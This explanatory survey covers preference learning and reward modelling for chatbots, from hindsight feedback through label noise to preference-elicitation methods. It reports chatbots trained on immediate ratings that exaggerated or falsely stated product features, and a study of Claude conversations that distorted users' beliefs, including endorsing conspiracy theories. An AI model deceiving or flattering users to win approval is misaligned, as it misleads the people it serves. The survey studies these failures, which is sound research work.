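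The timing matters because a chatbot can influence what a shopper expects. Suppose that a suitable TV is worth 1 to a shopper, an unsuitable one is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the shopper thinks a TV is suitable with probability *p*, buying it seems worth

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Suppose the true probability is 0.3. An honest chatbot tells the shopper this, so the shopper expects to lose 0.4 by buying and doesn't buy. A chatbot that exaggerates might raise the shopper's estimate to 0.9, which makes the purchase seem worth 0.8, and the shopper leaves happy. Immediate feedback rewards the exaggeration, since 0.8 is more than 0. But buyers who see the outcome find that the purchase was worth −0.4 on average, so hindsight feedback rewards the honest chatbot.

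This is roughly what happened in the simulations. As the chatbots trained on immediate feedback, the simulated shoppers grew more satisfied while making worse purchases. In one example, a chatbot falsely stated that two of the three TVs had 8K resolution, while one trained on hindsight feedback correctly stated that none did.

The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of the two chatbots. Each person had a requirement to meet and rated the service before and after finding out whether their purchase met it. The researchers measured regret by whether buyers then kept or returned the item. They scored an unsuitable purchase as −1 and no purchase as 0. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option.

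| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots scored about the same on the first rating but differed by more than a point on the second, so collecting only the first would have missed the difference.

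The shoppers had believed something false about the product, but they applied the same requirement throughout, which the researchers had assigned them at the start. The experiment therefore shows that late feedback can correct mistaken beliefs, but not that people's later preferences are better than their earlier ones. The purchase was also imaginary, and AI models supplied all the feedback for training.

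Developers can't usually wait for real outcomes, and it would be wrong to let annotators suffer the results of bad medical advice in order to get better ratings. Liang and colleagues therefore have a model simulate the outcome. They argue that inaccuracies in the simulation matter less if the simulator doesn't see the conversation, because the chatbot then can't influence the errors and gains nothing by misleading the user. They acknowledge that long chains of cause and effect would be harder to simulate than a purchase. For something like a poem about a goldfish, there may be no outcome to simulate.

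### Which judgment should count

Later judgments are not always better informed. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the model might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases of each kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe signs got a thumbs-up more often than average.

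The researchers also found a small number of users who had acted on what the model told them. Some had sent personal messages that it wrote for them and regretted doing so. "I should have listened to my own intuition" was a typical reaction. Others had adopted conspiracy theories that the model endorsed, then ended relationships or moved away. Most of this second group still believed the theories. If a developer had asked everyone to rate the model again later, the people who had sent the messages might have lowered their ratings, but the most thoroughly misled users would probably still have approved. The researchers could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation, so they can't say how common either reaction was.

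Cheng and colleagues' results suggest a milder version of the same problem. If an agreeable answer convinces someone that they were right and they never apologize, they may not hear the other person's side. A month later they could still think the advice was good, because it shaped what they learned afterwards. People can also grow attached to a choice once they have defended it, as those who accepted a swapped photograph did in the choice blindness experiments.

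Luck can distort later judgments too. If a chatbot accurately describes an investment as having an 80% chance of paying off, one in five people who take it will lose money and may blame the advice. Averaging ratings over many users would correct for this, but a single late rating may reflect the quality of the advice less accurately than an immediate one.

The immediate reaction can also be the one that matters. Someone who talks to a chatbot after a bad day may just want to feel better that evening, and has no reason to change their opinion of the conversation a week later. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that users' approval of the conversations flagged in the study could partly reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else.

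A later judgment deserves more weight when the person has learned something relevant that the answer itself didn't influence, such as a TV's true resolution or the other side of a quarrel. The passage of time alone is not enough. Cheng and colleagues suspect that people would like sycophantic answers less once they recognized them as sycophantic. They could easily have tested this by asking for a second rating at the end of the study, after they told participants whether their model had been set up to agree or disagree with them.

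## What a reward model learns when preferences depend on context

Most reward models give each response a single score, although people's opinion of a response can depend on what they need it for, what else is shown with it and when they are asked. Fitting such a model to people's choices always produces scores, even when no single score per response could describe what people want.

### Hidden context

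In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. It might be who the annotator is, what instructions they followed, or what they wanted the answer for, like the birthday card Chloe had in mind.

Suppose that people use a chatbot in two ways. In 70% of uses, a short answer is worth 1 to them and a long one 0.8. In the other 30%, the short answer leaves out what they need and is worth 0, while the long one is worth 1. On average, the answers are worth

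short: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70

long: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.86

A developer who could offer only one of them should offer the long one. But if annotators always choose the answer that is worth more to them, the short one wins 70% of comparisons. Let *d* be the short answer's score minus the long one's, and *P* the chance of choosing the short one under the Bradley–Terry model. The average loss is

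−0.7 log P − 0.3 log(1 − P)

This is smallest when P = 0.7, which gives

d = ln(0.7 / 0.3) = ln(7/3) = 0.85

So the short answer scores 0.85 higher, and training makes the language model more likely to give it. The comparisons record that the long answer usually loses, but they don't record the margins, which are only 0.2 when it loses and 1 when it wins.

More comparisons would not help, as Siththaranjan and colleagues prove with two imaginary populations. In both, response A is worth 0 to everyone. In the first, response B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, for an average of 1. In the second, it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, for an average of −1. Half the people choose B in both populations, so no method that uses only their choices can determine whether B is better or worse than A on average.

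With more than two responses, the best-fitting scores make each response's predicted wins add up to its actual wins:

sum of predicted chances of beating each other response = sum of actual shares won against each

Raising a response's score raises every term on the left, so responses that win more of their comparisons on average get higher scores. The Borda count, a voting rule, ranks candidates the same way. The result assumes unlimited data, annotators who compare every pair equally often, and a reward model flexible enough to give each response any score.

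The rule can pass over a response that most people prefer. Siththaranjan and colleagues give this example:

| Response | Worth to people | Average worth | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 to 60% of people, 0 to the rest | 6.0 | 60% |
| B | 3 to 90% of people, 1 to the rest | 2.8 | 65% |
| C | 2 to everyone | 2.0 | 25% |

A beats each of the others 60% of the time and has by far the highest average worth. But B beats C 90% of the time, which puts B's fitted score about 0.15 above A's. If annotators had never seen C, A would have scored 0.41 higher than B.

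*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the Borda count as favoring responses that many people find acceptable over those with deep support. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), this may be one reason some models feel like "the safe average" even without explicit safety training.

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which saves most users a little time but greatly harms the few who need the grant. The researchers don't conclude that strong preferences should always count in full, since that could let a small group with extreme views decide. Averaging also requires a way to compare how much an answer matters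 to different people.

The example of short and long answers assumes that people always choose the answer worth more to them. If they choose with some randomness, as in the Bradley–Terry model, a slightly preferred answer wins only slightly more than half the time. With the worths above as scores, the short answer would win 55% of comparisons in the uses where it is better and 27% in the others, or 47% overall, so the long answer would correctly score higher. If people chose more sharply, as though the worths were five times as large, the short answer would win 51% overall and wrongly score higher. Randomness in people's choices can therefore help, because it makes the win rates reflect how much they care. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) cites a related proof that the worst-case shortfall from using the Borda count grows at least in proportion to how sharply people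 choose.

### Near copies on the menu

Some developers ask annotators to choose among three or more responses. The usual way of fitting scores to such choices extends the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A chosen) = e^a / (sum of e^score over all the options)

This formula builds in independence of irrelevant alternatives, the assumption that adding an option leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, show how near copies break it. Suppose a chatbot guesses people's favorite pet, and people split evenly between "dog" and "cat". Now add "feline". Cat lovers don't mind which word they pick, so the shares become 50% for "dog" and 25% for each of the others. To match these shares, the model must score "dog" higher than "cat" by

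ln(0.50 / 0.25) = ln 2 = 0.69

Nobody likes cats any less than before. This differs from the attraction effect, in which adding a worse third option changes how people choose between the other two.

Near copies can also reverse a majority preference. If 60% of people prefer concise answers and everyone chooses among two concise answers and one verbose one, the concise ones get 30% each and the verbose one gets 40%. The reward model then scores the verbose answer ln(4/3), or about 0.29, higher than each concise one. When Xu and colleagues simulated training on larger sets of answers, the language model ended up writing almost only verbose answers.

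They prove that this failure occurs, and concise answers score lower, if people choose concise answers less often than random clicking would on menus that contain both kinds. Suppose menus have four answers and the starting model writes concisely 80% of the time. Concise answers then fill 66% of the places on mixed menus, so they score lower even if a 60% majority prefers them. A starting model that already writes what most people like makes the problem worse, because the popular answers split people's choices.

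Comparing answers in pairs avoids this kind of vote splitting. Random clicking between one concise and one verbose answer would choose each half the time, so the style that most annotators prefer is chosen more often than chance. Standard RLHF therefore gets Xu and colleagues' example right as long as annotators compare two answers at a time.

Pairs are not enough for every training method. Xu and colleagues also examined "inclusive learning", which tries to make a model write each kind of answer as often as people prefer it. In their example with 10 possible concise answers and 100 verbose ones, it should write concisely 60% of the time. But the method matches the odds between individual answers, so each concise answer becomes only 1.5 times as likely as each verbose one. The total chance of a concise answer is then

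(10 × 1.5) / (10 × 1.5 + 100) = 13%

There are far more ways to write a thousand words than ten, so the researchers expect this method to favor long answers.

They suggest converting choices from longer menus into pairs, but warn that this may have its own flaws. The obvious conversion, which counts the chosen answer as beating each of the others, does not solve the problem. In the example with two concise answers, each one still beats the verbose answer only 30 times for every 40 times it loses. Having annotators rank all three would work better, because the 60% who like concise answers would put both above the verbose one.

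Even with ordinary pairs, the mix of responses can change which one scores higher. Suppose that 35% of people rank three answers A, B, C, 25% rank them A, C, B, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% against A and 75% against C, for an average of 57.5%, so A scores higher. If the developer adds a near copy of C, A still wins 60%, but B's average rises to 63.3% because it also wins about 75% against the copy. B now scores higher than A, although no one's preferences have changed.

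Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that standard fitting has this weakness and propose giving less weight to responses that resemble others. To test this, they had GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris and play annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard fitting, descriptions about romance scored highest at first, but descriptions about art scored highest once the researchers added near copies. With the weights, adding the copies barely changed the scores. The experiment used one prompt and simulated annotators, and Procaccia and colleagues say it doesn't show how often near copies cause trouble in practice. Their method also needs a good measure of which texts are alike, and two answers can share most of their words but differ in the one fact that matters.

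### Reversed labels

In both of these problems, annotators report their choices correctly. Wu studied what happens when some labels are wrong. He took 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic's public preference dataset, reversed a random share of the labels, and trained two kinds of reward model, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). He tested them on 8,552 other comparisons with their original labels.

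One measure was the reward margin, the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. Wu estimated that it halved for DeBERTa when 16.3% of labels were wrong, and for Gemma when 32.6% were wrong.

A smaller margin is not necessarily a fault. If people choose a response with probability *p* and someone then reverses a share *s* of the labels at random, the response wins

(1 − s) × p + s × (1 − p)

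For a close pair, this multiplies the score gap by about 1 − 2s, so the gap halves when s is 25%. Where 95% of people agree, the gap halves when s is about 15%. A reward model should be less confident when its labels are less reliable, and the better response still scores higher as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong.

Accuracy held up much better. With 10% of labels reversed, the share of test pairs that the reward model ranked correctly fell by only 0.9 percentage points, which Wu thinks a developer would be unlikely to notice. But the model's ranking changed on about 11% of test pairs. If the accuracy figures are comparable, about 6% of test pairs went from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. Many of these were probably close pairs, where small changes in training can reverse the ranking. The correlation between scores and length also rose, from 0.16 with clean labels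 to 0.29 with 30% of labels reversed.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found a similar gradual decline as it replaced more labels with random ones. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell from 84.3% to 80.4% with a quarter of the labels randomized, and to 75.7% with half. Accuracy fell least on safety and more on difficult chat questions and reasoning. Shifting ratings systematically, as if annotators used the scale differently, did little harm.

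In Wu's experiment, labeling errors on close pairs, where people are most likely to be inconsistent, had a much larger effect than errors on clear ones. When he reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, DeBERTa's ranking changed on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when he reversed the 30% with the largest margins. However, Wu reversed every label in the targeted group. Annotators who guessed would get about half of them right, so his experiment introduced more errors than guessing would.

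Wu also tested whether bad labels lead to worse answers. For each of 200 prompts, he generated 64 responses, used a reward model to pick the best, and scored that pick with the reward model trained on the original labels. The benefit of choosing from more responses shrank as corruption increased. It disappeared when half the labels were reversed, as it must, because reversing half at random leaves no information in them. The corrupted reward models' own scores for their picks still rose with the number of responses, as the highest score would under any scoring rule. So a developer can't tell from rising reward alone that the answers are improving.

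### Correcting for random errors

One reply to these results is that random errors average out. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves prove a version of this. If what people want from a response varies in the same way for every response, and independently between responses, standard fitting ranks responses by their average value. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) adds that if everyone agrees which of two options is better, a single reward ranks those two correctly, however much people disagree about other options. Anyone who prefers the worse option to some rival also prefers the better option to that rival, so the better option wins at least as often. This supports using ordinary RLHF where one answer is plainly better.

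A developer who knows how often labels are wrong can also undo the shrinkage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. If a share ε of labels is wrong, the corrected loss is

[(1 − ε) × loss with the recorded label − ε × loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2ε)

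At ε = 50% this requires dividing by zero, because the labels carry no information. For a single pair, the correction amounts to estimating the true share of people who prefer a response as

(recorded share − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

If annotators choose a response 68% of the time and 20% of labels are wrong, the true share is 0.48 / 0.6 = 80%.

This correction widens the gap between responses but never changes which one is ahead. That makes matters worse when the minority has a good reason for its choice. With ε = 20%, the correction raises the short answer's share from 70% to 83% and nearly doubles its lead over the long answer, from 0.85 to 1.61, because it treats many of the people who needed a long answer as having chosen it by mistake.

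Error rates also vary. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that people disagree more about ambiguous prompts, and that reinforcement learning can amplify the resulting mistakes because the language model learns to exploit them. Some uneven errors are easier to handle. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, different error rates for the two possible labels are equivalent to one shared rate. So if the answers are shown in random order, a habit of picking the first one could act like ordinary noise, but a habit of picking the longer one would not, because it favors the same answer every time.

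### Distributions in place of single scores

A reward model can also give each response a range of possible scores. In one of Siththaranjan and colleagues' designs, each response has a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ, and

P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. A large spread suggests that the response's worth depends on something the reward model doesn't know. In another design, the reward model assigns probabilities to ten possible scores.

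The researchers tested both designs on data that mixed two goals. Some labels favored the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, and nothing told the reward model which goal applied. They had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data so that the prompt would not give the goal away. They then used 187 pairs of replies to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The table includes the ten-score design, which did better than the bell curves:

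| Reward model | Labels | Preferred the harmful reply | Agreed with people about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, ranked by average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, ranked by worst 1% | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came entirely from ranking replies cautiously, by the worst 1% of each distribution. Ranking them by the average of each distribution did worse than using the single score. Cautious ranking makes sense for a harmful reply that is excellent by one standard and terrible by another, but it would also reject a poem that half the readers love and half dislike.

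The distributions also helped detect hidden context. In the ten-score design, the response explained 63% of the variation in worth when the labels were only about helpfulness, 53% when they were only about harmlessness, and 41% when the two were mixed. A developer could use a low figure as a warning to look for a missing variable.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that comparisons don't fully determine the bell curves. For instance, doubling every mean and every spread leaves all the predictions unchanged. This doesn't change how responses rank, but when two answers have been compared only with each other, many combinations of means and spreads fit equally well and can rank them differently under a cautious rule.

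The proposed solution is to collect two more labels for each response, showing whether it clears a low bar and a high bar. If the bars are at 0 and 1, and 84% of people place a response above the low bar and 50% above the high one, the only bell curve that fits has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1. If 98% place it above the low bar and 50% above the high one, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is about 0.5.

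Fang and colleagues trained reward models on four datasets where annotators disagreed. When trained on one of these, MultiPref, a 3-billion-parameter model reached 71.7% on RewardBench with a single score, 73.2% with ordinary bell curves, and 78.4% to 82.1% in the versions with the extra labels. During reinforcement learning, answers scored by another reward model kept improving under the versions with the extra labels after they had begun to get worse under the version with ordinary bell curves.

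It is hard to say how much of this gain came from representing disagreement better, because the extra labels came from a strong reward model or AI judges and so also supplied information about quality that the ordinary models never had. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, two of the versions trained on MultiPref scored 56.3% and 58.2%, below the single-score model's 59.3%, although results for other datasets were better.

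A bell curve has one peak, so it can't show that people split into two camps. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He et al., 2026) uses the technique behind many image generators to sample scores from a distribution of any shape. In a comparison with repeated human annotations, these distributions had more peaks where annotators disagreed more. But preference comparisons don't show how far apart the peaks should be. When training on comparisons alone, the researchers set the target score for every chosen response one point above the target for the rejected one. The resulting distribution can show that people disagree about a response, but not how strongly they feel.

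Disagreement is also different from having too little data. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) shows how to turn a distribution into a single reward that is lower where the reward model is uncertain. More labels would reduce uncertainty caused by a lack of data, but they would not remove the disagreement that Siththaranjan and colleagues describe.

Other models drop scores and predict the winner of each pair directly, so they can represent circular preferences. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) shows that these models need more annotations and that their errors give a language model more to exploit. A model with scores can learn about a response from every comparison that includes it, but a completely unrestricted pairwise model learns about each pair only from annotations of that pair. Ten responses form 45 such pairs.

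### Telling the reward model the context

If a developer knows what someone wants an answer for, a reward model can use that information. In the example with two uses, a chatbot that gives short answers when they are better and long ones otherwise gives answers worth 1 on average, compared with 0.86 for always giving the long answer. If the chatbot has to guess the use and is equally accurate for both, it still does better than always giving the long answer as long as it guesses right more than 68% of the time.

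Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, separate the two tasks involved. They prove that

total error ≤ error in judging responses in the true context + difference made by assuming the wrong context

To test the first task, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo create more than 20,000 examples in which the better response depends on the context. In one, a user asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A response that discusses nutrition and history is better for a nutrition class, while one that discusses the restaurant business is better for a business competition. Without the context, reward models did no better than guessing. Given a sentence about what mattered, an existing 7-billion-parameter reward model chose correctly 86.7% of the time, and 98.5% after the researchers trained it on similar examples.

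Existing models did not always follow instructions. When the researchers asked for bad answers to be rated higher, the same reward model still agreed with the normal preferences in 64.8% of a set of Chatbot Arena comparisons. Training lowered this to 51.8%, and the figure for GPT-4 Turbo was 39.3%. Current models may follow such instructions better than these older ones.

Finding out the context is harder. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, adding a context that GPT-4 inferred from the prompt and the two responses raised the trained reward model's accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 was also shown which response the voter chose, accuracy rose to 90.9%, but the inferred context could then simply give away the answer. On two other datasets, contexts written by the researchers, who knew what each part of a benchmark was testing, added about three points.

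Pitis and colleagues also had GPT-4 infer a user's profile from past choices. Across five invented users, the reward model's accuracy was 52.8% with no profile, 63.7% with one inferred from two choices, 76.2% with one inferred from 32, and 80.3% with the true profile. But GPT-4 had made those choices by following the profiles, so the invented users were probably more consistent than real people. In PRISM, where the choices came from real people, personal information improved accuracy much less.

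### Which failures each method can repair

The right correction depends on why people's choices vary. If annotators with no opinion guess evenly between answers, they shrink the gaps between scores without changing the order, and correcting for random error can restore the gaps. If they all favor the longer answer instead, the same correction will strengthen the scores' bias toward length. A distribution of scores can't distinguish annotators who have no opinion from people who firmly disagree, so the developer has to ask the same people again.

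Context-aware reward models suit people like Chloe if the developer records what each answer is for and the chatbot can find out its purpose when someone uses it. Where that is impossible, predicting a distribution of scores can at least reveal disagreement that a single score would hide, and a cautious rule can avoid answers that would be terrible for some users.

When someone like Ben forms a preference while answering, the question itself is part of the context. A developer could record the wording, the order of the answers and the other options, and train a reward model to predict how each affects the choice. The developer might then be able to correct for influences that everyone agrees are irrelevant, such as order, but still wouldn't know which of Ben's answers to two reasonable wordings better reflects what he wants.

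Dev's only difficulty is with words, so he needs none of these repairs. Asking him to describe the context might add errors that aren't in his choices.

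## Trials of methods that help people form and express preferences

A reward model can learn only from answers that people have seen. If a chatbot offers a user two poems about goldfish and neither includes a joke about the fish's memory, the user's choice can't show whether they would have liked one, and they may never find out. Some researchers therefore show people more varied options, or train models to help them work out what they want before they choose.

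### Options that differ

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) found in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that the answers models write for annotators to compare are usually too alike to show how people's preferences differ. In their example, a user writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the model almost always writes secular replies, annotators rarely get to choose between the two.

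The researchers first surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips, and chose among four responses. One was an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama 3.3. The researchers picked the other three to differ in values, with two taking opposite sides and the third balanced. Most prompts used one of two contrasts that explain much of the variation in the World Values Survey. The first sets religion and tradition against reason and social change, and the second, economic and physical security against self-expression.

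The researchers scored each choice 1 for the secular or self-expressive response, 0.5 for the balanced one and 0 for the traditional or security-minded one, then averaged each person's scores. In every country, people's scores were spread widely around the middle. The researchers also had 21 models answer the prompts in their own words, and an AI judge scored the answers the same way. In English, the scores of all 21 models were almost entirely in the secular and self-expressive corner. Only 41% of people scored at or above the lowest model score on both contrasts.

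Some of the spread among people may be noise. If the two contrasts were equally common, each person saw about seven prompts for each. Someone who picked at random among the three prepared responses would be expected to average about 0.5, but roughly a quarter of such people would average at least 0.2 above or below that by chance. The balanced response may also have been chosen more often because it fell between two extremes, like the middle camera in the compromise effect. Neither problem explains why the models all lean the same way.

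This lean limits what preference data can contain. When a model wrote four answers independently, at least one was traditional for only 15% of prompts on average, and at least one put security first for 30%. Making the model's choice of words more random didn't reliably help. If each answer has a chance *q* of being traditional, the chance of getting at least one in four is

1 − (1 − q)⁴

which comes to 15% when *q* is about 4%. At that rate, a developer would need about 23 answers to have a 60% chance of including a traditional one.

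Zhang and colleagues reached 60% with four answers by having the model write all four at once and telling it to make them "represent diverse values," without naming any values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of prompts with a security-minded answer rose to 53%.

To test whether this helps training, the researchers took the prompts from PRISM and prepared three sets of answers: independent answers from one Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and deliberately varied answers from the same Llama model. An AI judge chose whichever answer better fit a given value, such as tradition, and the researchers trained models on its choices. Models fine-tuned on the varied answers expressed the value better than the original model about 70% to 90% of the time, compared with about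 half the time, or chance level, for models fine-tuned on either of the other two sets.

The judge acted like an annotator who holds one value firmly and cares about nothing else, and it also graded the results. The experiment shows that varied options make such a preference learnable, but not how much they help with real annotators, who may hold a value weakly or care more about clarity.

Zhang and colleagues then used the method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. At the start of each conversation, annotators chose among three deliberately varied answers and one ordinary one. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can see how their choices differ. The median annotator had 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, which gives researchers more evidence of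 each person's tastes.

A developer who uses this method still has to decide what kind of variety to ask for. Asking for diverse values may produce a religious and a secular reply to someone in mourning, but it probably won't produce two poems about a goldfish, one with a joke about its memory and one without. If two answers differ in values, tone and length, a choice between them doesn't show which difference mattered.

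### A tree of intents

An annotator usually sees one set of options for each prompt, but a user can go through several rounds of drafts. In *DISCOVERLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models to use those rounds to help people find out what they want. The paper describes a user who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson, dislikes the formal draft, and requests a "unique tone." The model asks what kind of tone, but the user doesn't know. The user then finds a highly emotional draft too intense and a toned-down version too distant. After several more turns, the user realizes that the essay should be restrained but still personally revealing.

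Training a model to do this is hard because nobody can observe how much a user has worked out so far. The researchers therefore had a language model play the user and gave it a hidden set of wishes, which they call intents.

These intents come from a finished piece, such as a story posted on Reddit. An AI model lists the piece's specific features, then makes them vaguer in steps, so that "tabby cat" becomes "cat" and then "pet." It arranges the results in trees, with vague intents at the top and specific ones below. A typical piece yields five or six trees, for matters such as subject and tone, with about 27 intents in all.

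The simulated user starts out knowing only a few of the vaguest intents. They can discover a more specific intent only if they have already discovered the one above it and the model's reply satisfies the specific one or asks about it directly. For example, a user who knows that the story needs a pet will discover that the pet should be a cat when the model writes about a cat.

Near misses, such as a dog when the intent is "cat," also help uncover the intent. Each one adds 0.25 towards a hidden threshold between 0 and 1. If the threshold is 0.6, a draft about a dog leaves 0.35 to go. If the next reply suggests a hamster and a rabbit, it adds 0.5 and passes the threshold, so the intent moves from "undiscovered" to "emerging." The threshold then resets, and more near misses can make the intent fully discovered.

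The simulated user can state only the intents they have discovered. They can hint at an emerging intent, perhaps by asking for a smaller animal, but if an intent is still undiscovered, they can say only that something feels wrong. They therefore can't answer an open question such as "What type of pet?", but they can recognize that they want a cat when they see a draft about one. By the same rules, "Would you like a cat?" should also work, since it mentions a cat for the user to recognize.

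For each reply, the model earns

reward = number of newly discovered intents − length penalty

For most of the training, the penalty was 0.001 for every token (a word or part of one) beyond 250, capped at 1. A 650-token reply that uncovers two intents earns 2 − 0.4 = 1.6.

To create training data, the researchers had two OpenAI models reply to the simulated user at every turn. They recorded the reply with the higher reward as preferred and continued the conversation from there. They then trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on the resulting data. The simulator's rules took the place of human annotators' judgments throughout.

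### Simulated users and real ones

Kim and colleagues compared the trained models with ordinary versions and with versions that they had merely instructed to help users discover what they want. They also tested CollabLLM, a version of Llama that Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, had trained to collaborate with users, often by asking clarifying questions. The table shows the percentage of intents that simulated users had discovered after five turns, leaving out those that every model uncovered and those that none did:

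| Model | Creative writing | Technical writing | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ordinary | 38.2 | 49.1 | 45.6 |
| Llama, instructed | 37.7 | 43.6 | 40.0 |
| CollabLLM | 37.3 | 45.8 | 43.0 |
| Llama, trained with DiscoverLLM | 42.4 | 49.0 | 51.6 |
| Qwen, ordinary | 35.2 | 40.7 | 47.0 |
| Qwen, instructed | 39.0 | 41.3 | 47.0 |
| Qwen, trained with DiscoverLLM | 45.2 | 48.2 | 48.7 |

Training helped in five of the six cases and made no difference in the other. But uncovering more intents didn't always lead to better work. In finished pieces of creative writing, the trained Llama in the table satisfied 28.4% of the user's most specific intents, compared with 30.0% for ordinary Llama. The trained Qwen satisfied 33.7%, compared with 30.8% for the instructed version.

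Ordinary Qwen kept revising a single draft, and in 91% of three-turn stretches it never offered alternatives or asked a question. A version trained only to imitate good conversations had the opposite problem, and in 43% of stretches it only offered alternatives or asked questions. The version that uncovered the most intents in creative writing alternated between revising a draft and offering alternatives or asking questions. In one conversation about a corporate fugitive, where the user had been vague about the setting and technology, a DiscoverLLM model offered three different directions, and the user realized that the story should have a cyberpunk setting and stolen technology.

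Instructions made Llama worse because it mostly asked questions that simulated users couldn't answer, whereas Qwen responded to the same instructions by offering concrete options. The researchers had built the simulator so that open questions would fail, so this result doesn't show that they fail with real people. The advantage of training persisted when the researchers used different AI models to play the user and when they tripled the weight of near misses. The trained Llama even did better than CollabLLM in a test modeled on CollabLLM's own, where users know their whole goal from the start.

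In the study with real people, 75 participants wrote a story, poem or personal essay with ordinary Qwen, instructed Qwen or a version trained with DiscoverLLM. The interaction was rated at least 8 out of 10 by 80% of those who used ordinary Qwen, 72% of those who used instructed Qwen and 84% of those who used the trained model. If each group had 25 people, as these percentages suggest, 21 people rated the trained model that highly, compared with 20 for ordinary Qwen. A difference of one person is far too small to show that people prefer the trained model. No group used CollabLLM, so the study also doesn't show whether people do better with drafts or with questions.

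One participant said the trained model "anticipated what I was thinking." Others found its options overwhelming or somewhat standardized, and one complained that the model had removed an idea entirely when asked to adjust it.

The simulator also assumes that users never drop an intent after discovering it. Kim and colleagues checked this against the 75 real conversations and found a clear reversal in only four, such as a user who asked for fantasy and then for something grounded in reality. However, they read only the conversations that an AI model had flagged, so they may have missed some reversals. They also looked only for contradictions in what people wrote, so they might not have counted someone who lost interest in an idea without saying so, or who relaxed a standard, as Shankar and colleagues' participants did when their criteria drifted.

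### When asking is enough

Questions are quicker to read than drafts, and they work well for many preferences. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test with 388 participants. GPT-4 questioned some of them for five minutes about what they like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Others wrote a short paragraph about their preferences instead. GPT-4 then predicted how each person would judge new cases. In all three areas, its predictions were better after it asked yes-or-no questions than after it read a paragraph, though the study was too small to establish this for the question about stealing bread. People also generally found yes-or-no questions less demanding than writing.

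One participant wrote that email addresses should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu. The participant probably didn't mean to exclude university addresses and just hadn't thought of them. Asking about .edu addresses would have been enough to reveal this.

Ordinary RLHF gives models little reason to ask, because a question can look less helpful than a full answer if annotators judge only that reply. Wu and colleagues therefore scored each reply by what came after it. They had GPT-4o mini play the user for the next few turns, and averaged the following score over several possible continuations:

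score = success at the task − length penalty + engagement

In one example, a user wanted a program that splits a text file into words. Ordinary Llama wrote one immediately, but the program also deleted common words, which the user hadn't asked for. CollabLLM first asked about the user's requirements. Llama's answer scored higher than CollabLLM's question for immediate helpfulness, but lower once the researchers counted the next two turns.

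In a study where 201 people wrote documents with different models, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6%, and people finished 10.4% faster than with ordinary Llama. In a separate test, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, compared with 15% for GPT-4o, but it also asked unnecessarily on 28% of clear questions, compared with 4% for GPT-4o.

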